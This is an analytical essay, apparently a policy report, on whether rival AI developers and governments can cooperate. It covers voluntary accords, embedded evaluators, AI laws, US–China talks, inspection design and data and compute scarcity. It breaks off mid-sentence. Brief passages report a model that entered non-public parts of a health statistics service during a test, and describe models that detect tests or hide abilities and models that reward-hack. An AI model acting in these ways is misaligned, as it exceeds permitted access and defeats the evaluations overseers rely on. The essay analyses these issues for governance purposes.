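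The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also committed to having "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing these dates. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore keep its commitment to hire an auditor even if the first report took two years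 to arrive.

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. This is a serious weakness in an agreement between rivals. If auditors find that Google and OpenAI each meet their own standards, neither company learns whether the other is equally careful, because the two sets of standards may be quite different. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually solve this problem. But Amazon and Microsoft have not signed, nor has any Chinese company, and as Gan found, the Accord would not slow the race.

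A government could provide a better comparison by testing every company's models in the same way. Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework for such reviews. Three months later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged him to publish it. An unpublished framework may still help the government find dangerous models, but it does little to reassure a company that its competitors face the same tests.

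### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the Accord by letting outsiders work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

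OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group examines only the topics it has agreed on with OpenAI. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are relevant because hidden models make it harder for companies to trust each other to slow down. METR now works inside two direct competitors. If both promised to limit their pace, METR could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping its promise, without revealing technical secrets. But nobody has given METR that job, and both companies let it in voluntarily and could presumably ask it to leave.

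Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. According to the Associated Press, one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and if they are right, evaluators will have a harder job.

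### Laws that cover several rivals at once

A company that obeys a law knows its competitors must obey it too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

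California's law also partly covers hidden models. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

The fines are small, though. A first violation in New York costs at most $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in in under half an hour. If being first to AGI is worth many billions, a fine of this size won't change whether a company cuts corners. Bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits may matter more.

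The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in Europe have had to document them. For the most powerful models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, companies must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining companies that breach these duties in August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the company in the example could be fined up to $600 million.

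Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

None of these laws sets a maximum pace. The American ones mostly require companies to publish and follow safety plans they write themselves, so a careful company and a careless one could both comply. The European law comes closer to a common standard because officials can decide that a company's assessment isn't good enough. It also applies to Chinese companies that sell their models in Europe, but officials would find it hard to control a model that anyone can already download.

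### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the White House published a fact sheet that evening, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a plan for a communication channel for AI incidents.

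The Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day. The two governments' statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

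On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would also cover methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). This goes beyond a 2024 joint statement, in which Xi and President Biden said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new pledge would work. Compliance would also be extremely hard to check, because a country could meet the pledge by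 having a general approve whatever a computer recommends.

The incident channel is equally vague. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning. For example, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing that one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during a test in June 2026. An incident like this harms nobody in China, but it might be the kind of early warning the channel is for.

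Even a well-designed communication channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. His ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

### Why the two governments distrust each other

Bessent said in November that the countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI. He has also called Chinese models "dangerous", saying people use them in cyberattacks, and argued that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption,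 Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the administration's broader position as a "rejection of global governance".

China's public statements are friendlier. Speaking at the same dinner as Bessent, Ambassador Xie Feng asked both countries to make cooperation their main theme and manage their differences properly, according to the Chinese-language 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). But Beijing has objected for years that American limits on chip exports are meant to hold back China's development. The Commerce Department tightened those limits again three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

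China has also been reluctant to accept limits on nuclear weapons, saying the United States and Russia should reduce their much larger arsenals first. In 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with Washington, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing could easily make the same objections to an agreement on AI. If both countries promised not to add compute, the United States would keep about seven times as much as China.

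### What inspectors would have to check

A country that distrusts its rival would want to check any promise that affects who wins. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to do this, including satellite images, customs records, whistleblowers and visits to data centres. The useful methods depend on what was promised.

| What to check | Ways to check it | What a country could still hide |
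|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and customs records, satellite images, electricity use, visits | Smuggled chips, or chips from a secret factory |
| Training runs | Records kept by the chips, repeating parts of a run | Training split between sites or disguised as ordinary use |
| Unreleased models | Resident inspectors, usage records, interviews with staff | A copy of a model at a secret site |
| Safety tests | Inspectors' own tests of the model | A different version of the model, or abilities it conceals |

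Chips are the easiest place to start checking compliance, because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones and data centres need a lot of electricity. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so a training run of that size would take one chip about 2.9 million days. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, which would use roughly 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes.

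If the developer could wait a year, it would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts. A data centre of that size is much harder to pick out from ordinary ones. But the developer would lose nine months, which defeats much of the purpose of cheating in a race. Inspections can therefore be useful even if they miss some secret projects, provided they force those projects to be small and slow.

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need a way to check what they are used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat a few parts of it and check that the results match the fingerprints. The developer would have to explain any fingerprint that matches no declared run.

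Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country secretly uses 1 percent of its declared chips for a forbidden training run. An inspector who examines 300 declared chips at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that took part, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. This works only if the inspector knows about the chips and nobody can tamper with the chips' records.

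Models are much harder to track. One with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Resident inspectors could ask for records of which models a company's researchers use, and talk to the researchers in private. They would probably learn a lot, but they couldn't count the copies of a model. More efficient training methods would make monitoring even harder, because developers would need fewer chips.

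Safety tests are easy to repeat, but their results may be wrong even when inspectors test the right model. Inspectors can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the model they test is the one the company uses. But the model may detect the test and behave better than usual, or the developer could have trained it to hide an ability.

Inspections also reveal secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals often fail to reach agreements because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose them to attack. The problem is at least as bad in AI, where an inspector who understood a new training method could pass it on from memory. Companies can reduce this risk by using an evaluator they both trust, such as METR, but the United States and China would have to find or create one.

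### How good do inspections have to be?

In Abraham and colleagues' model, with the shared danger *c* at 10, a country expects a payoff of 60 if both hold back, 66 if it cheats and AGI arrives before its rival responds, and 50 if it cheats and the rival responds in time. By this rough estimate, cheating is worthwhile only if AGI has more than a 62.5 percent chance of arriving before the rival responds.

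Suppose AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each month. If it doesn't arrive, inspectors have a probability *d* of discovering the cheating that month. The chance that AGI arrives before they do is then

0.05/(0.05 + 0.95*d*)

The rival may also need some time to respond after the cheating is discovered. The table gives a country's expected payoff from cheating, and the country does better by cheating if that payoff is above 60.

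| Monthly chance of discovery | Rival responds at once | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61.6 | 62.8 | 63.6 |
| 5% | 58.2 | 60.3 | 61.8 |
| 10% | 55.5 | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| 30% | 52.4 | 56.0 | 58.6 |

Inspections don't have to be very good if the rival can respond quickly. A monthly chance of discovery just above 3 percent is then enough to deter cheating, even though inspectors would typically need years to find anything. If the rival takes a year to respond, the monthly chance has to be about 12 percent. If it takes more than about 18 months, even certain discovery in the first month would not be enough.

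Inspections have to improve as AGI gets closer. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each month, inspections need a 15 percent monthly chance of discovering cheating when the rival responds at once. If the rival takes six months to respond, no inspection is good enough. Inspections also have to be better when governments are less worried. If *c* is 2 instead of 10 and the monthly chance of AGI is again 5 percent, inspections need at least a 37 percent monthly chance of discovering cheating, even when the rival responds at once.

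False alarms limit how sensitive the inspections can be. If inspectors have a 2 percent chance each month of wrongly accusing an honest country, there is a 38 percent chance of at least one false accusation within two years. An agreement that ended at the first accusation would probably not last long. Governments could instead respond to an accusation by demanding a closer inspection, although this would give a cheating country more time.

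### Treaties with inspectors and without

The best example of a treaty with thorough inspections is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of land-based missiles. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles as the other side's inspectors watched. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Soviet city of Votkinsk for 13 years, and their counterparts lived beside one in Utah. These inspectors had a role similar to that of the evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they came from a rival country and the host could not simply ask them to leave.

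The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans all biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, arguing that they would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

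The missile treaty had inspections partly because missiles are easy to count, so the inspections themselves may not have made the difference. A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory. Large AI data centres resemble missiles in that satellites can find them, but AI models and training methods resemble pathogens in that they are easy to copy and have many legitimate uses.

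Inspections can also fail. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. Inspectors later gained wider rights to look for undeclared activity in countries that agreed to this, and an AI agreement would need such rights from the start. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some precedent for inspecting private companies. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants around the world, most of which have never been involved with weapons.

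Even when a country discovers cheating, it may take years to act. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the missile treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. That delay was tolerable because the forbidden missile would not have given Russia a permanent victory, but a similar delay would have made the AI agreement in the example above worthless.

### Which agreements are within reach

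Rivals find it easiest to agree to report accidents, because they give up little by sending a warning and it hardly affects who wins. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, and both superpowers signed it. Washington and Beijing have agreed to the equivalent of the hotline but have not publicly defined what they must report.

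Common safety practices are harder to achieve because some slow developers down. The American companies have accepted audits, but against standards they chose themselves. Governments could start by sharing tests. If a Chinese laboratory learned a better way to check whether a model can help make biological weapons, it would have its own reasons to use it, so Washington would not need to verify that it did. In the EconoTimes article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder this.

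A limit on speed requires rivals to give up the advantage they are competing for, and no two AI developers have agreed to one. Rivals have accepted limits on other technologies. In 1958, for example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing in September 1961 and carried out more than fifty tests by the end of the year. The United States conducted an underground test within two weeks, but was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

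The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. This suggests that rivals can accept a limit on a dangerous technology if they can check compliance without letting inspectors into their countries. A ban on very large data centres might meet that condition, but a ban on using AI to improve AI would not.

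The closest precedent for a long pause may be the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which stopped most battleship construction for ten years. It had no inspectors, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. The treaty allowed Japan only three fifths as much battleship tonnage as Britain or the United States, and Japanese naval officers came to resent the limit. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, but the treaty required two years' notice, which gave the others time to prepare. A country that gave the same notice before leaving an AI agreement might build AGI before the two years were up.

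## Would a shortage of training data make rivals cooperate?

A shortage of training data could slow every AI developer, even without an agreement. Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and people write new text much more slowly than companies add computing power. If text ran short, rivals might gain less by rushing and more by sharing what they have, but they might also compete harder for the text that remains.

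### Why larger models need more data

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 models. Researchers call it a scaling law:

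*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. Having too small a model adds *a*/*N*^α to the loss, and having too little data adds *b*/*D*^β, where *a*, *b*, α and β are constants.

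Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found mistakes in the original fit and corrected the constants:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations. With these constants, a developer uses its compute best by training on around 20 tokens per parameter, so the data should grow in proportion to the model's size.

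Suppose a developer has 20 trillion tokens and a model with 1 trillion parameters. The table gives the loss above *E* as the developer's compute grows. In the middle column, the developer has no more text and spends all the extra compute on a larger model. In the right-hand column, it has unlimited new text and increases model size and data in equal proportion.

| Compute | Data stays at 20 trillion tokens | Data grows with the model |
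|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 100 times as much | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 times as much | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.028 | 0 |

When the amount of training data is fixed, the first hundredfold increase in compute still removes more than 40 percent of the avoidable loss. The next hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.005, about a third of what it would if text were plentiful.

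These figures are only illustrative. The original models had at most about 16 billion parameters. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gets almost the same constants from the same results but finds that more flexible curves fit better. Loss is also only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### How much text is left?

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They used the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, and the average amount of text per page to reach a central estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without making their models much worse.

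Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Allowing for both quality and repetition, Epoch AI put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. If that growth continued, a single training run would use the whole stock in about 2028, and very probably by 2032.

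Published training sets have since grown more slowly. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, and with growth of 2.4 times a year, the largest sets would have reached about 100 trillion by mid-2026. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports just over 32 trillion tokens, and *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a model built partly for Korean, reports 12.5 trillion. From Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4, growth was only about 1.4 times a year. At that rate, the largest published set would not reach 300 trillion tokens until about 2032 or 2033. The leading American companies mostly keep these figures secret, so their training sets may be larger.

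According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies paused the growth of pretraining because they ran short of chips and found cheaper ways to improve their models, so the slower growth does not prove that text is running out. But if only 10 to 40 percent of the 510 trillion tokens is worth using, companies have just 50 to 200 trillion good tokens to train on without repeating any. DeepSeek's training set is already between a sixth and two thirds of that size, though it probably includes text from outside the web.

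### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text about four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text. Gains remain worthwhile up to about 16 passes and end at about 40, according to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026).

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured this more precisely by comparing models trained repeatedly on the same text with models that saw only new text. A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of a new one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after about five passes for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for models trained on 300.

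If the amount of text is fixed, larger models can make fewer useful passes over it. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Eventually more compute makes the results worse, because the model fits the quirks of its training text instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. For 500 million tokens of text, Chai and Xiong predict that the best model has 164 million parameters and trains on the full text about five times.

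If roughly the same proportions held for 30 trillion tokens, the best model would have about 10 trillion parameters and take about 10²⁸ operations to train. This is a very rough guess, because it assumes the pattern holds for 60,000 times as much text. But it suggests developers can use a lot more compute before they run out of useful general text. Transformer reports an estimate that even a tenth of those 10²⁸ operations would occupy at least 200,000 chips.

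Better training methods can get more out of the same text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that a stronger penalty on large parameter values cut the damage from repeating text by about 70 percent. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that hiding random parts of the text during training helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) shows that training several models and combining them gets more from a fixed collection of text. Several of these methods use extra compute to make up for missing text, so they most help the developers who already have the most chips.

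### Data that developers make themselves

Models can also write their own training data. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. But when models train repeatedly on their own output, that output can become less varied and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples.

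Reinforcement learning is now the most important substitute for human text. A developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug, and a program scores its attempts, for example by running tests on the code. The developer then adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

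Good training tasks are a scarce kind of data. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, found that a task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on environments, the simulated settings in which models attempt these tasks. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. That is a large sum, but much less than the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI alone expected to spend on compute for research and development in 2026.

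Making good tasks is the harder problem, because models find ways to get a high score without doing the task. Developers call this reward hacking, and preventing it takes many rounds of checking. A model also learns nothing from tasks it always fails or always completes, so developers need harder tasks as their models improve. Even so, developers can pay for more tasks, which they can't do for another internet's worth of data.

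### How scarcity could favour restraint

The argument that a data shortage would make rivals cooperate starts with the claim that it would slow progress. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. Forethought expects further delays once AI takes over AI research. Developers now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations, but no expert can demonstrate how to do better than the best humans. There will also be far less text about techniques AI has just invented than about those that people have discussed for years.

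Forethought would be surprised if these delays more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. It also doesn't expect them to stop progress from accelerating, because each later step would be harder by about the same proportion. This forecast relies on AI finding ways to learn from much less data. Forethought is unsure how much the data efficiency of pretraining has improved so far, so the delay could be longer.

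One inference from the race models is that rivals are more likely to show restraint when AGI is further away, because each has more time to respond if the other cheats. In the earlier example with a rival that takes a year to respond, lowering AGI's monthly chance of arriving from 5 to 2.5 percent would cut the expected gain from cheating from 7.4 to 4.2.

A shortage of training data could also give labs less reason to cut safety work. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs move compute from safety to capability research mainly to win the prize. If a lack of data were slowing that research, the extra compute would speed it up less, so using that compute for safety instead would reduce a lab's chance of winning by less.

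Finally, rivals could gain by pooling their data. Suppose two developers both have the same 20 trillion tokens of public text, and each has another 10 trillion of its own. Pooling would take each from 30 to 40 trillion tokens and reduce the part of its loss due to limited data by about 10 percent. Developers of open models already do some of this. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), which covers 14 projects, describes data partnerships with conditions agreed in advance, including one between AI Singapore and Google Research. But some of the datasets these projects create or recreate offer little competitive advantage, and rivals in a race would need to share datasets that offer more.

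### Why rivals hoard data instead

Pooling data is much less attractive to a developer who has more to share. If one developer has 20 trillion private tokens and its rival has none, the first would give up its whole data advantage by sharing and get no data in return. Two equally matched developers gain no advantage over each other by pooling, so the only benefits are getting ahead of everyone else or reaching AGI sooner.

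Scarcity also makes exclusive data more valuable. Once the developer in the first example has 100 times its original compute but still only 20 trillion tokens, doubling its training text would reduce the model's loss more than making the model another hundred times larger. A shortage therefore weakens one reason to race for compute but gives developers a strong reason to race for data.

AI companies already compete for training data. PBS (2024) reported that companies such as OpenAI and Google were racing to secure sources of data. Barber and Denain found that an exclusive training task or environment costs four to five times as much as one that the seller can also offer to other labs. The higher price may mostly compensate the seller for losing other customers, but a lab that pays it still thinks that keeping the task from rivals, or keeping its own plans secret, is worth the extra money.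 Labs are also building more tasks in-house, partly to hide their training priorities. Companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build tasks from their own users' data.

Private conversations are the largest reserve of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but competing companies control them. Meta, for example, owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and also develops AI. Training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy, and much of the text is of low quality. Even using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

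Companies outside the AI industry have similar reasons not to share their data. If a bank or manufacturer lets an AI developer train a model on its records, the model may help its competitors. Forethought reports that the winning sales pitch to businesses is currently "we will never train on your data". It expects that many companies will eventually agree to exclusive deals, in which a model learns from a company's data but works only for that company. Models would learn more slowly this way than if companies pooled their data.

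Exclusive data could increase the first-mover advantage, since the developer with the most users would collect data that nobody else could buy. But there is little sign so far that private data has given any developer a lasting lead. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and rivals can commission similar training tasks when they see what a competitor's model can do.

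### Sharing data is different from agreeing on safety

Labs that pool data to build stronger models are cooperating, but they may make the race more dangerous. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that labs should work together on safer AI to avoid a race to the bottom, and that governments should allow this under competition law. That argument doesn't cover pooling training data in general. If a data shortage is keeping AGI distant, pooling brings AGI closer without making the labs more careful.

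In practice, the two kinds of cooperation overlap. A lab that shared its methods for preventing reward hacking would help its rivals build more trustworthy models, but also more capable ones.

Eduard Kapelko's *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* proposes to make it safer for labs to pool resources by charging them a fee. In this model, a matchmaker finds labs whose data, compute or discoveries complement each other and arranges for them to share. Sharing makes AGI more valuable to each lab, so they deploy it sooner and have less time for safety research. The matchmaker charges them for the extra expected damage and spends the money on alignment research.

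Suppose that after *t* years of safety research, an AGI has a chance of 1 − e^(−0.2*t*) of being safe. A disaster does damage of 200, and the value of AGI grows by 20 percent a year. If a deal raises that value by 10 percent for each of two labs, they deploy about half a year earlier. Cutting safety research from 5 years to 4.5 raises the chance of disaster from 37 to 41 percent, which adds nearly 8 to the expected damage. Kapelko's formula, which uses a slightly simpler approximation, gives an increase of about 7.4 for each lab.

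The labs will accept the deal only if they gain more than the fee, which in this example means AGI must be worth more than about 74 to each of them. Better data doesn't change this threshold, because it speeds the labs up more and so raises the fee. Kapelko expects large labs to gain far more than any reasonable fee, but this is doubtful when the harm from a possible disaster far exceeds the value of AGI. The labs should then turn down the deal, which is the right result because pooling would do more harm than good.

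But labs in a voluntary scheme can still pool data privately and avoid the fee. Kapelko relies on private deals being difficult, because labs have to find compatible datasets, agree on who owns the results and check that both sides comply. The matchmaker can also refuse to work again with labs that go around it. These deterrents are weakest when the danger is greatest, because the fee rises with the danger and labs save more by avoiding it.

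The scheme also fails if more than a critical share of the alignment research makes AI more capable, however many deals are arranged. In a stricter version of the model, if any of the research has this effect, a large enough number of deals backfires. Kapelko also considers a direct deal between the main American and Chinese government programmes highly unlikely, given export controls and other restrictions, so the scheme would mostly apply to labs within one country or bloc.

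### Where data is short now

A shortage of data is not currently holding back AI progress as a whole, but some kinds of data are scarce. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematical text and medical data as especially scarce. In coding and mathematics, developers can make up for much of the shortage by training models on tasks that a computer can check.

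| Kind of ability | Main source of data | How short it is in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English | Public text | More text helps less than before, but the stock probably isn't exhausted |
| Less common languages and medicine | Small or private collections | Scarce, and hard to replace |
| Coding and mathematics | Tasks with automatic checks | Developers can make more, but good ones are expensive |
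| Office work | Company records and copies of business software | Much of it is private, though developers are buying many new tasks |
| Judgement in AI research | Records of how researchers choose experiments | Little exists |

The last two rows matter most for AGI because it has to do most kinds of intellectual work. Forethought thinks a shortage of data on research skills could significantly delay the automation of AI research if models remain poor at applying what they learn to new kinds of tasks.

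A shortage of training data would probably not make rivals cooperate. Developers all have the public text that would be easy to share. Most of the data they lack is private or made to order, and whoever has it can profit by keeping it from rivals. A shortage might still give governments more time to negotiate before AGI arrives, but they could not count on it, because one lab could discover a way to train models on much less data and keep the method secret.

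## Do hardware limits and efficiency gains loosen the race or tighten it?

Developers with plenty of data still need compute to train on it. Whether compute holds them back depends on how much exists, how much it costs, and how much they need to reach a given level of capability. A shortage of chips slows the leader and its followers alike, but a better training method can let a follower do with a few hundred chips what once took thousands.

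### How fast compute is growing

| Quantity | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5 times as much |
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 5 times as much |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times as much |
| Compute needed for a given capability | About a tenth as much |

The first three figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Sales of new computing power grew even faster in 2023, about sixfold. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as customers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Training runs have grown fastest because developers keep spending more on them. Their cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute.

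The last figure, which measures algorithmic efficiency, is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The rate is hard to measure because companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach top scores on the tests needed to compare old models with new ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds much faster progress, with the compute needed to match an existing model halving every two months.

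Running a finished model is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because chips and software improved and partly because sellers competed.

The largest training runs can't keep growing twice as fast as the supply of chips. If one developer's compute grew fivefold a year while sales of new compute grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year. If it started at 5 percent, in a little over four years it would need all the new compute the industry sold. Epoch AI thinks the leading labs still use a minority of the world's AI compute, but expects them to take a much larger share within a few years. Their compute could then grow only about as fast as chip production, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

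Electricity is another limit, though it has not stopped growth yet. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. But the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Catching up with a tenth of the budget

Suppose a leader has just trained a new model, and a smaller developer has a tenth of its budget. If the cost of matching that model falls threefold a year, the smaller developer can afford to do so after

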